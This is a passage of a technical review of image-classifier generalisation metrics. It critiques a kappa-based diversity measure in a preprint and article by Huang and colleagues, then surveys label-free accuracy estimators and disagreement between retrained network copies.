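Huang and colleagues concluded in both the preprint and the article that CLIP does not outperform EfficientNet, although on both datasets the family with the lower error changed between the preprint and the article. In the preprint they explained the result by suggesting that transformer-based CLIP models, which they had left out, might do better. In the article they instead pointed out that CLIP had learned from text as well as images, while their tests used only images.

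These errors are not directly comparable between the two families, because each trade-off point has its own noise level, share of unseen classes and model size. Some points also don't match any tested model. No CLIP network in the test has 116 or 163 million weights, and no EfficientNet network has 20, 22 or 23 million, so the search must have interpolated between models.

It is also unclear what the error column contains. Huang and colleagues call these values "generalization bounds", but they are measurements, not mathematical limits. Their formula for the error rate gives the generalisation gap, which can be 0 even when a model's test error is high.

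A linear classifier trained on 50 classes cannot assign a fifty-first label, so it should misclassify every image from an unseen class. Yet the article's two ImageNet error rates are slightly lower than the shares of unseen classes. Subtracting the training error or interpolating between conditions might explain this, but neither version of the article describes how unseen classes are scored.

### Kappa as a count of conflicts

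In the preprint, kappa compares a model with itself. For each class, such as "cat", Huang and colleagues turn the model's output for an image into two yes-or-no decisions: whether the image belongs to that class, and whether it belongs to another class. These two decisions place each image in one of four cells.

| | Cat: yes | Cat: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Another class: yes** | a: conflict | c: clear decision |
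| **Another class: no** | b: clear decision | d: conflict |

An image goes into cell a if the model gives high and very similar probabilities to several classes, including cat, and into cell d if these probabilities are low and very similar. Huang and colleagues also put "failed samples" into cell d, which are images with a very high loss or a very low probability in the output. Loss is the penalty a model receives for giving the true class a low probability. The preprint gives no numbers for "high", "low" or "very similar", or for the threshold that identifies a failed sample.

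Kappa is then the agreement between the two decisions, corrected for chance. Many conflicts produce a high kappa, which Huang and colleagues interpret as low diversity and poor generalisation.

Ensemble researchers also associate high kappa with low diversity, but they use kappa to compare two models, which can agree because both are right. The preprint uses it to compare opposite decisions within one model, such as "cat" and "another class". If these agree, the model has contradicted itself or failed to decide. A low kappa in the preprint therefore means that the model decides clearly. It doesn't show that the model's answers or mistakes vary.

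The formula has an odd result for a classifier with no conflicts. If a and d are both 0, then

kappa = −2bc / (b² + c²)

When a two-class table has no agreement, kappa is −2bc/(b² + c²), where b and c are the counts in the two disagreement cells, so it is never positive. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) derives this expression in a study of kappa as a score for single classifiers. If a model assigns 1,000 images evenly to 50 classes, each class has b = 20 and c = 980, and kappa is −0.041. If it divides the images evenly between two classes, kappa is −1 for both. The best possible kappa therefore depends on the number of classes and how often the model uses them.

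True labels have no effect on b or c. A model could separate 50 classes perfectly but, with complete confidence, give every class the name of another. It would be wrong on every image, but without the rule for failed samples its kappa would be −0.041, the same as a perfect model's.

The rule hardly changes this. If it counts only images with low output probabilities, it misses confident mistakes entirely. If it counts images with a high loss, it catches them, but moving them into cell d can't make kappa positive. The sign of kappa is the sign of ad − bc, and a is still 0. For example, if the rule moves half of the 1,000 images into cell d evenly across the classes, then b = 10, c = 490 and d = 500, and kappa rises from −0.041 to −0.020. (If all the images are in cell d, both the observed and chance agreement are 1, and kappa is undefined.)

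A decisive but wrong model would therefore have a better diversity score than CLIP or EfficientNet, whose kappas in the preprint lie between 0.075 and 0.164. The combined metric would still penalise this model because it includes the error, but kappa would count in the model's favour.

In the preprint's results, kappa and error can rank models differently. On CIFAR-100, CLIP had a lower error than EfficientNet (0.852 against 0.902) but a higher kappa (0.164 against 0.139), which is supposed to indicate low diversity and therefore poor generalisation. On ImageNet, EfficientNet had the better score on both measures. The preprint's kappa might contain information that the error lacks, but two comparisons under unequal conditions cannot show that this information is useful. CLIP's trade-off point on CIFAR-100 also had much noisier images, and the noise might have caused the extra conflicts.

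### Kappa with the truth

In the article, kappa is the share of images on which the model's label matches the true label, corrected for chance. Huang and colleagues again consider one class at a time, so each label records only whether the image belongs to that class.

The article's formula for kappa is a familiar way of scoring the performance of one classifier. *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009), which the article cites in support of kappa, lists this use alongside two others: measuring agreement between two classifiers and estimating how similar the members of an ensemble are. Only the ensemble use relates to diversity, and it requires at least two models.

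| | Preprint, 2024 | Article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What kappa compares | two decisions by the same model | the model's labels and the true labels |
| Interpretation of a high kappa | low diversity, poor generalisation | high diversity, good generalisation |
| Score that enters the search | kappa | 1 − kappa |
| True labels needed for kappa | only if the failure rule uses the loss | yes |

The article does not mention the change. The preprint by Huang and colleagues is still at its first version, so anyone who reads only the preprint will find the earlier definition and the opposite interpretation.

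The two definitions can also rank the same models differently. Models A and B each mislabelled four of the ten photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. We assume that neither had any conflicts or failed samples, so their final labels are enough to calculate the preprint's kappa.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled dog, cat, rabbit | 7, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Test error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
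| Mean kappa, preprint's definition | −0.47 | −0.77 |
| Mean kappa, article's definition | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| More diverse according to the preprint | | yes |
| More diverse according to the article | yes | |

Model B spreads its labels more evenly, but model A is more diverse under the article's definition because of the mistakes it makes. A misses half of the cats, two of the three rabbits and no dogs, so its average error per class is 0.39, compared with 0.42 for B. B is more diverse under the preprint's definition in this example because, without conflicts, that definition depends only on how often the model uses each label. With 50 classes, even label frequency has almost no effect, because the mean kappa is −0.041 if the model uses all the classes equally and −0.040 if it uses only two.

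### Why the article's kappa nearly repeats the error

Suppose a class makes up a share q of the test images, and the model predicts it equally often. The number of images of the class that the model misses then equals the number of false alarms, which are images of other classes that the model assigns to this one. If the missed images make up a share m of all test images, so do the false alarms, and observed agreement is 1 − 2m.

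Chance agreement is q² for both labels being in the class, plus (1 − q)² for both being outside it. The highest possible agreement exceeds this by 2q(1 − q). Therefore

1 − kappa = 2m / [2q(1 − q)] = m / [q(1 − q)]

The error for the class is the share of its own images that the model misses, or m/q. Substituting this gives

1 − kappa = class error / (1 − q)

For example, if 1,000 images are split equally into 50 classes, each class has 20 images and q is 0.02. If the model misses 6 of the 20 images in one class and raises 6 false alarms, the class error is 0.300. Observed agreement is 0.988 and chance agreement is 0.9608, so kappa is 0.694. The supposed measure of diversity, 1 − kappa, is 0.306, which is just the class error divided by 0.98.

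The article does not report this relation, but its published values fit it closely.

| Dataset and family | Reported error | Error divided by 0.98 | Reported 1 − kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.284 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.608 |

The calculated and reported 1 − kappa differ by at most about 0.01. Under the preprint's definition, the two scores were far apart, for example 0.364 and 0.087 for CLIP on ImageNet. They became almost equal only when Huang and colleagues changed the definition.

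The match isn't exact, and the calculation assumes that the reported error is the average test error per class, that the classes are equally common, and that each class is predicted as often as it occurs. On ImageNet, 1 − kappa is slightly smaller than the error, which couldn't happen if all three assumptions held exactly. Uneven predictions or interpolation between conditions can cause such a difference. The number of classes hardly matters, since with 100 equal classes the divisor would be 0.99 instead of 0.98.

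For a single class, uneven predictions can have a large effect. Suppose the model still finds 14 of the 20 images but assigns 40 images to the class in total. The class error is still 0.300, but the extra false alarms raise 1 − kappa to 0.548. This kappa therefore reflects false alarms, which the class error leaves out but standard performance scores already include. Kappa is 0.452 here, and the F-measure, a common score that counts both missed images and false alarms, is 0.467. The two are always close for rare classes.

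Averaging over classes also weakens the effect, because a false alarm for one class is a missed image of another. Calculating a single kappa for all the classes together removes the effect. When 50 classes are equally common in the test data, chance agreement is 1/50, however the model distributes its labels. So 1 − kappa equals the overall error divided by 0.98, and two models with the same error have the same kappa.

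Ferri and colleagues found a similar result in practice. They applied six learning methods to 30 datasets, with 100 training runs for each combination, and compared 18 performance scores. Within a dataset, the average correlation between accuracy and kappa was 0.98. There was almost no difference between the two on datasets with balanced classes, but they differed more on imbalanced datasets.

1 − kappa is nearly equal to the error, so it adds little to the search for a trade-off point. If 1 − kappa equals the error divided by 0.98 for every class, then its mean, standard deviation and 10th percentile are the error's divided by 0.98. All six summaries then add up to 2.02 times the sum of the three error summaries. Including kappa therefore affects the search in almost the same way as removing it and halving λ, the weight of the penalty.

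Huang and colleagues also plot kappa against error for each class and call this one of the "well-known" kappa-error diagrams. Each point in Margineantu and Dietterich's diagram stands for a pair of models, but in Huang and colleagues' plot it stands for one class, and kappa measures one model's success on that class. When classes are equally common and the model predicts each as often as it occurs, the points must lie on a straight line, so the plot can't show a relation between diversity and error.

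### When kappa and error separate

The divisor 1 − q is close to 1 only for uncommon classes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images belong to one class. The model misses 90 of them and wrongly assigns 90 of the other 100 images to this class. Its error for the common class is only 0.10, but 1 − kappa is 0.10/0.10 = 1, so kappa is zero. The model's overall accuracy is 82%, but random labelling with the same proportions would do equally well.

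Kappa can also change when the mix of classes in the test set changes, even if the model treats each kind of image the same way. Suppose a model finds 70% of the images in a class and wrongly assigns 1% of all other images to it. Its kappa for that class is 0.69 if half of the test images belong to the class, but 0.12 if only one in 1,000 does.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that Cohen's kappa is not robust to class imbalance and proposes mixing it with Youden's J. J is the share of images in the class that the model finds, minus the share of other images that it wrongly includes. In the example, J is 0.69 however rare the class is.

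Delgado and Tibau's stronger objection is that a worse classifier can receive a higher kappa. They compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between true and predicted labels. The two scores are identical if the table of true and predicted labels is symmetric, for example if a model that separates cats from dogs mislabels as many cats as dogs.

In one of Delgado and Tibau's asymmetric three-class examples, the number of correct answers stays at three while the total grows from 117 to 10,107. The correlation falls from −0.39 to −0.49, as one would expect, but kappa rises from −0.10 to −0.01. Kappa stays below zero, however, so both classifiers do worse than chance. It is also negative in every two-class case where they prove such a reversal. The example is a reason not to use kappa to compare very poor classifiers, but it is less relevant to models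 that are mostly right.

The claim that a model with little variety in its answers will generalise poorly is also strongest when the classes are imbalanced. Suppose ten of 100 patients are ill. One model labels everyone healthy. Another identifies five of the ill patients and wrongly labels five healthy patients ill. Both models are 90% accurate, but the first has a kappa of 0 and the second has a kappa of 0.44.

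Suppose both models are then used at a clinic where half the patients are ill, and each model's error rates on ill and healthy patients stay the same. The first model's overall error rises to 50%, while the second's rises to only 28%. The first model's lower kappa correctly indicated that it would do worse on the new patients, although the two models were equally accurate on the original ones.

Even in this example, the developer doesn't need to interpret kappa as diversity. The first model found none of the ill patients and the second found half, which explains the result more directly. From these detection rates and the false alarm rates, the developer could calculate both models' errors at the new clinic without kappa. The example also covers only a change in how common the classes are, not new kinds of images or noise.

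The test classes in the article were probably balanced, since the standard CIFAR-100 test set and the ImageNet validation set each have the same number of images per class. If Huang and colleagues kept these proportions, their experiment was unlikely to show what information kappa can provide beyond error.

### The comparison with theoretical measures

Huang and colleagues also used their testbed to examine 23 theoretical measures of generalisation. Researchers calculate these measures from properties of a trained network, such as the size of its weights or the margins by which it separates its training examples. In theory, networks with higher values generalise worse.

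Most of the measures came from *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), which also used the sign error, a score for how often a measure ranks two networks wrongly. The score is 0 if the measure always ranks them correctly, 1 if it always reverses them, and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

Huang and colleagues compared models of different sizes on noisy images and, separately, on images from unseen classes. They left out kappa because the theoretical measures concern only error. The comparison therefore shows whether the measures agree with error in the testbed, but not whether they agree with the combined metric or whether kappa is useful. The preprint's abstract nevertheless stated that most of the measures did not correlate with results from the "proposed practical metric". The article's abstract more accurately refers to results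 from the testbed.

The results are also less negative than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most theoretical measures are inconsistent with the observed error. In three of the four comparisons, most measures ranked the models at least as well as a coin flip, which would have an expected sign error of 0.5. On noisy images, 30% of the sign errors exceeded 0.5 for ImageNet and 100% for CIFAR-100. On unseen classes, 43% did for ImageNet and 21% for CIFAR-100.

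The article also contradicts itself about CIFAR-100. According to the text, all the sign errors for noisy images are above 0.5, but the table of the three best measures lists them as 0.47, 0.17 and 0.10. The table lists 0.50, 0.64 and 0.71 for unseen classes, so the two sets of values may have been swapped.

Each sign error is based on very few models. Eight EfficientNet networks form 28 pairs and five CLIP networks form ten. These networks also differ in more than the number of weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Dziugaite and colleagues used more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying the width, depth, learning rate and amount of training data. None of their 24 measures did better than chance in its worst setting, though some did well on average.

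Other work also gives reason for caution about theoretical measures, but it does not support kappa. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), Zhang and Louis argue that small changes in training can greatly alter a measure while hardly affecting the network's performance. For example, changing the learning rate can reverse the trend in the path norm, a widely used measure based on a network's weights. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) finds that distribution shift substantially changes how well many measures predict performance, although a smaller group remains fairly stable. Huang and colleagues' testbed includes such shifts, in the form of noisy images and unseen classes, so a measure that fails there might still work on new images from the original source.

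In the preprint, Huang and colleagues name only the narrow range of architectures as a limitation. In the article they add that model size, noise and unseen classes do not fully explain how a model behaves. They don't list the definition of kappa or its overlap with error as a limitation in either version. They plan to add tools that explain individual predictions and to organise a competition, and they have made their data and results public. No published reply or independent use of the metric has been found so far, but searches by title can miss later work that discusses it under another name.

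### How to test whether diversity adds information

A study supporting the claim would have to find that models with lower diversity do worse on later data than other models with the same error. This requires many more than 13 networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) provide a template for such a study in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image networks, systematically varied common training settings and examined over 40 measures. Most earlier papers proposed a measure after testing it on only a few models.

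A researcher could train many networks and measure each one's error and diversity on one test set, then its error on a second test set with different images, such as photographs from other places. Using half of the networks, the researcher would fit one formula that predicts the second error from the first error alone and another that also uses diversity. The researcher would then test on the remaining networks whether the formula with diversity predicts better.

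The formula without diversity should also include the error and false alarms for each class. Otherwise kappa could appear useful only because it summarises them, as it did for the two models of ill and healthy patients. Dziugaite and colleagues' results are a reason to report each type of new data separately, because a good average can hide settings in which a measure always fails.

A single kappa between a model's predictions and the true labels, computed over a balanced test set, is an exact function of the error, so we know without an experiment that it can't improve a prediction that already makes full use of the error. The average of the article's per-class kappas could add information only if the predictions are uneven across classes or some classes are more common than others. The preprint's kappa could add more, because models with the same error can have different numbers of conflicts,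 but "conflict" would first need a numerical definition.

The published data might allow a small version of this test. One could check whether error and kappa on clean images together predict a network's error on noisy images better than clean-image error alone. With only 13 networks from two families, a positive result would be weak evidence, but it would address the claim that low diversity signals poor generalisation.

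## How evenly one model spreads its predictions over the classes

Diversity can also be measured within a single model, as how evenly it spreads its predictions over the classes. This measure requires neither a second model nor true labels, so researchers have used it to judge how accurate a model is on unlabelled data.

### The prediction matrix

Most classifiers output a probability for every class for each example. The prediction matrix has one row per example and one column per class, so every row adds up to 1. A common measure of confidence is the average of the highest probability in each row. Prediction spread depends on the columns and is high when the classes receive similar shares of the predictions.

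*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* measured spread by counting the examples that a model assigned to each class and calculating the entropy of the shares. The entropy is the sum of −s ln s over the classes, where s is a class's share, and it is highest when all the shares are equal. Models A and B, which labelled ten photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits, have entropies of 0.80 and 1.05, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

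The paper compared this entropy with accuracy for four networks on ImageNet-C, which alters the same photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. For every network, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy across the resulting 95 versions was above 0.95.

### The nuclear-norm score

Confidence and spread can each mislead. A model that is certain every photograph shows a cat has the highest possible confidence. A model that always gives cat and dog 50% each has a perfectly even average prediction but cannot tell them apart. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* combined the two properties in one score, which takes four steps to calculate for n examples and k classes:

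1. Multiply the transpose of the prediction matrix by the matrix itself, which gives a table with k rows and k columns.
2. Take the square roots of this table's eigenvalues. These are the singular values of the prediction matrix.
3. Add up the singular values. The sum is the nuclear norm.
4. Divide by √(min(n, k) × n), the largest value the sum can have.

Suppose a model labels four photographs, two as cats and two as dogs, with complete certainty. The table from the first step has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are √2 and √2. Their sum, 2.83, equals the maximum, √(2 × 4), so the score is 1. If the model is certain that all four are cats, the diagonal is 4 and 0, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the score is 2/2.83 = 0.71.

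| Predictions for four photographs | Average confidence | Singular values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two certain cats, two certain dogs | 1.00 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.00 |
| three certain cats, one certain dog | 1.00 | 1.73, 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 90% cat for two, 90% dog for two | 0.90 | 1.41, 1.13 | 0.90 |
| four certain cats | 1.00 | 2.00, 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% cat and 50% dog for all four | 0.50 | 1.41, 0 | 0.50 |

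When every prediction is certain, the singular values are the square roots of the number of examples assigned to each class. Square roots rise fastest near zero, so moving a prediction from a common class to a rare one increases their sum. If the model assigns every example to one class, the score is 1/√k, provided there are at least as many examples as classes. This is 0.71 for two classes and 0.03 for 1,000.

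A low score can occur because the model is unsure of its predictions or because it predicts only a few of the classes, and the score alone does not show which. The model in the third row of the table is less confident than the one in the fourth but has a higher score.

### Why collapse can reveal mistakes

If a model labels more examples "dog" than there are dogs, the excess labels must be wrong. Model A labelled seven photographs as dogs when only three were, so at least four of its labels had to be wrong, and it made exactly four mistakes. Model B also made four mistakes but had only one dog label too many. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) use this gap between predicted and true class shares as a lower bound on the error, and note that the bound can be loose when the gap is small.

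The bound requires the true class totals but not the individual labels. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a model that puts every example into one class must be wrong on 90% of them.

No method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled test data without some assumption about that data, because the examples could have any labels. Lu and colleagues assume that the classes are as common as they were in training. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport, estimates error as the smallest average change that would turn the predicted probabilities into labels with the training proportions. If a model trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs predicts "cat" with 100% confidence for all four test images, two predictions would have to change to "dog", so the estimated error is 50%, whereas an estimate from average confidence would be 0%.

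The transport estimate of the error is never lower than the estimate from average confidence. Lu and colleagues tested both on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The transport estimate was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for average confidence.

### How closely the scores follow accuracy

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* tested the nuclear norm on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of birds. It reported R², which is 1 when a model's scores and accuracies on different test sets lie exactly on a straight line. The average R² for the nuclear norm was 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets. For the best confidence score, it was 0.92 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 0.73 on CUB-200.

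Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, obtained similar results for the nuclear norm on artificial corruptions, but much weaker ones on kinds of images that they had left out of training. Its average R² was 0.61 on PACS and 0.73 on Office-Home, two collections that cover several visual styles. They attributed the weaker results to overconfident predictions. Their own score, MaNo, did better, at 0.89 and 0.85, even though it does not measure spread. It depends on how large the model's normalised outputs are and does not depend on which classes they favour.

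Deng and colleagues then compared 12 scores in 2025. They used three networks each for CIFAR-10 and CUB-200 and five for ImageNet, two of them versions of CLIP. Besides the 19 ordinary corruptions, they tested six that account for a scene's depth, such as fog and motion blur (ImageNet-3D). They also tested real changes, including newly collected photographs, sketches and paintings. The table shows the average R² over the networks on the corrupted images.

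| Score | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | highest probability in each row | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Negative entropy | concentration of each row | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Thresholded confidence | share of examples above a threshold set on labelled data | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Average energy | raw outputs before conversion to probabilities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
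| Difference of confidence | accuracy on labelled data minus the fall in confidence | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MaNo | size of the normalised outputs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Class entropy | evenness of the average prediction | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Class transport distance | share of labels that would have to change to make all classes equal | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Nuclear norm | confidence and spread | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
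| Confidence Optimal Transport | change needed to reach equally common labels | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SoftmaxCorr | match between class correlations and an estimated class mix | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Information maximisation | class entropy minus the average entropy of the rows | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The nuclear norm was the most consistent score, and on plots of the real changes, most test sets lay close to the line fitted to corrupted images. Spread alone, measured by class entropy, had mixed results. The study reports an overall average of 0.914 for class entropy, but its figures for the individual networks average 0.83 if each benchmark counts equally, which is lower than the 0.87 for average confidence.

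The nuclear norm's advantage also varies between papers. For the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm's R² was 0.97 in both the 2023 and 2025 papers, while thresholded confidence's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.41.

Most of these test sets contain the same photographs with increasing damage. Stronger blur makes a network less accurate and also concentrates its predictions on fewer classes, so a high R² does not mean that the less diverse of two equally accurate models will do worse elsewhere. To estimate accuracy from the score, a developer needs to fit the line on labelled test sets, such as artificially corrupted images.

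### Ranking different models

Testing whether models with low diversity generalise poorly requires comparing models, as Deng and colleagues did in the second half of their 2025 study. They ranked many models on one unlabelled test set at a time and compared the ranking with the models' true performance. For ImageNet they used 180 models trained on its images and 90 that match images to text. For CIFAR-10 they used 65. A third group, which they call WILDS, included tissue slides from a cancer dataset and photographs from wildlife cameras. The table shows average rank correlations, with signs reversed for the two distances so that higher is always better.

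| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Negative entropy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Average energy | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Difference of confidence | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| MaNo | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Class entropy | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Class transport distance | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
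| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Information maximisation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On very noisy CIFAR-10 images, average confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05), while class transport distance reached 0.96. On new photographs resembling the original CIFAR-10 data, thresholded confidence reached 0.99 and the nuclear norm only 0.88. On the wildlife photographs and ImageNet-A, where some classes are more common than others, class entropy had correlations of −0.42 and −0.55, so models that spread their predictions more evenly tended to be less accurate.

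These results support a limited version of the claim, that models which neglect many classes tend to be less accurate on some balanced test sets. But researchers measure the spread of predictions on the new data, so it can reveal a failure already happening there. Deng and colleagues did not test whether a model's spread on its original data predicts how well it will do on new data.

### When one class really is more common

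Suppose again that ten of 100 patients are ill. A perfect and fully confident model has a nuclear-norm score of 0.89, because it labels 90 patients healthy and ten ill. A model that labels everyone healthy scores 0.71 and is 90% accurate. A model that confidently labels a random half of the patients ill gets the highest score of the three, 1, although it is the least accurate and is right only about half the time.

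Deng and colleagues tested imbalance by removing images from ImageNet-C to make some classes rarer than others. Average confidence and difference of confidence tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance, while the two scores based only on spread did poorly throughout. The nuclear norm and the other combined scores remained useful as long as the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one.

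This tolerance arises partly because moderate class imbalance lowers a perfect model's nuclear-norm score only slightly. If class sizes decline exponentially across many classes, the score falls by about 1% when the rarest class is 40% as common as the largest, and by about 5% when it is 10% as common.

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* tried correcting the score by replacing k in the divisor with a smaller number. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that number was 1,000 − 80(1 − r), where r is the estimated size of the ten rarest classes relative to the ten most common. If r is 0.1, the number is 928 and the score rises by about 4%. The correction helped on imbalanced versions of ImageNet-C, but the 80 was chosen by experiment and there is no reason to expect it to suit other datasets.

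A more general solution is to compare the predictions with the expected class mix instead of an even one. Lu and colleagues' original method uses the training proportions for this, as does *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). But on a set of online comments where the mix had changed since training, a variant of Lu and colleagues' method overestimated the error and was off by 4.7 points, while average confidence was off by 1.5. A radar detector would face the same problem if targets became more or less common than in training.

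*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models for tabular data. Changes in the inputs can be harmless, so the paper combines a measure of how much the inputs have changed with a signal that the model's predictions have collapsed onto one class. Its analysis still assumes that the model's confidence in that class matches how common the class really is.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the confidence for each class separately, using labelled data from the original source, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their method also estimates measures such as sensitivity, the share of ill patients that a model correctly identifies, because accuracy can be misleading when one class dominates.

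### Even predictions that are all wrong

A model can use every class equally and still get every label wrong. If it confidently labels two cats as dogs and two dogs as cats, its nuclear-norm score is 1, the same as a perfect model's, because swapping the class names only reorders the columns of the prediction matrix and leaves its singular values unchanged. A milder form of this occurs on ObjectNet, a dataset of images that show objects from controlled viewpoints and against controlled backgrounds. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* reports that networks often misclassify these images with high confidence and a high nuclear norm.

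Two models with the same score can also disagree with each other. The perfect model and the one that swaps cats and dogs both score 1, but they disagree on all four photographs.

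## Disagreement between retrained copies as an estimate of test error

Two models can have the same prediction spread and still disagree on every photograph, so comparing a model with another can reveal mistakes that its own predictions don't show. The easiest second model to obtain is a retrained copy, which has the same architecture and training recipe and differs only in its random seed, data order or training sample. For many image networks, the share of unlabelled examples on which two such copies disagree is close to their average test error, a finding known as the generalisation disagreement equality. Where it holds, a developer can estimate a network's error by training it twice and counting disagreements.

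The disagreement rate between two copies with the same test error can lie anywhere from zero to twice that error, so arithmetic alone does not make the two rates equal. If each copy gets 10% of examples wrong, a disagreement rate of 10% is halfway between these limits. With two classes, the disagreement rate plus twice the double fault (the rate at which both copies are wrong) equals twice the error, so in this example, when one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time. With more classes, the other copy can be wrong more than half of the time at the same disagreement rate, because two wrong copies can give different labels.

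### Co-validation

In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) studied how disagreement relates to error in two-class problems. They split the labelled data in half, trained a classifier on each half and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled examples.

Suppose that a share eₓ of all the classifiers that training could produce is wrong on example x. Two independently trained classifiers disagree on x when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaging over the examples gives the disagreement rate d in terms of the error e:

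d/2 = e − average of eₓ²

The last term depends on how the mistakes are distributed over the examples, and unlabelled data do not reveal that. But an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which gives the same limit as for the members of a majority vote, d ≤ 2e(1 − e). For errors below one half, this amounts to a lower bound on the error:

e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

At a disagreement rate of 0.32, the lowest possible error is 0.20, which occurs when each example is misclassified by 20% of the classifiers. If a fifth of the examples are instead misclassified by 80% of the classifiers and the rest by 20%, the disagreement rate is still 0.32, but the error is also 0.32.

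Madani and colleagues tested the bound with support vector machines on eight tasks, such as separating messages about baseball from those about hockey. They estimated test error as the larger of the bound and the training error. When they drew the training examples at random, this estimate was too low on every dataset. Cross-validation, which holds out parts of the labelled data in turn for testing, was more accurate.

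Disagreement did better in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The algorithm tends to choose difficult examples, so cross-validation tests the classifier on unusually hard cases and overestimates its error. Disagreement avoids this because it uses ordinary unlabelled examples. Madani and colleagues used their estimate to choose among 20 versions of a classifier trained on actively selected examples. Their estimate led to a better choice than two-fold cross-validation in 16 of 26 experiments and a worse choice in five, with five ties.

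### From separate training sets to different seeds

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate random subsets of the same data until each made no mistakes on its own subset. Each pair's disagreement rate on test data was close to the test error, rather than just a lower bound on it. This held approximately for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, including when the classifiers were weak because they were trained on few examples.

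Two classifiers with 50% accuracy on ten classes would agree on only about 28% of examples if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. If both had learned the same things from their data, they would agree on far more than 50%. Nakkiran and Bansal instead found that agreement stayed close to accuracy.

Disagreement nearly equalled error over the whole test set, but only because differences on individual examples nearly cancelled out. Disagreement was higher than error on many examples and lower on many others. These differences contradict a simple explanation in which every classifier gets easy examples right and guesses at random on hard ones. With ten classes, a random guess would match the true label 10% of the time and another classifier's guess 10% of the time, so disagreement would equal error on every example.

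Training on separate subsets has a practical cost, because each classifier sees only part of the labelled data. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked whether two copies could share all their training data. They trained pairs of networks, mostly ResNet18s, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, which changed the test error only slightly. The copies in a pair differed in one of four ways:

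- their initial weights
- the order in which they saw the same training data
- their training data
- both their training data and their initial weights.

Across settings, R² and a rank correlation between disagreement and test error were generally above 0.85. These values were high partly because they pooled networks trained with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Within either group, R² was around 0.7 and the rank correlation around 0.6.

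The test error was typically 90% to 100% of the disagreement rate when the copies had separate training data, and 100% to 130% when they shared it. A disagreement rate of 10% would therefore suggest an error of 9% to 10% with separate data and 10% to 13% with shared data. On harder tasks, where the networks got 50% to 60% of examples wrong, the error was within about 10% of the disagreement rate for separate data and 30% for shared data.

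The table shows averages over 100 ResNet18 networks for each kind of difference, all trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the copies | Test error | Disagreement rate | Disagreement minus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | +0.012 |
| Data | 0.341 | 0.354 | +0.013 |
| Initial weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | −0.030 |
| Data order | 0.335 | 0.302 | −0.033 |

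As expected, copies trained on the same data share more mistakes than copies trained on different data, but the effect is surprisingly small. When two copies differ only in the order in which they saw the training images, their disagreement rate is still nine tenths of their test error.

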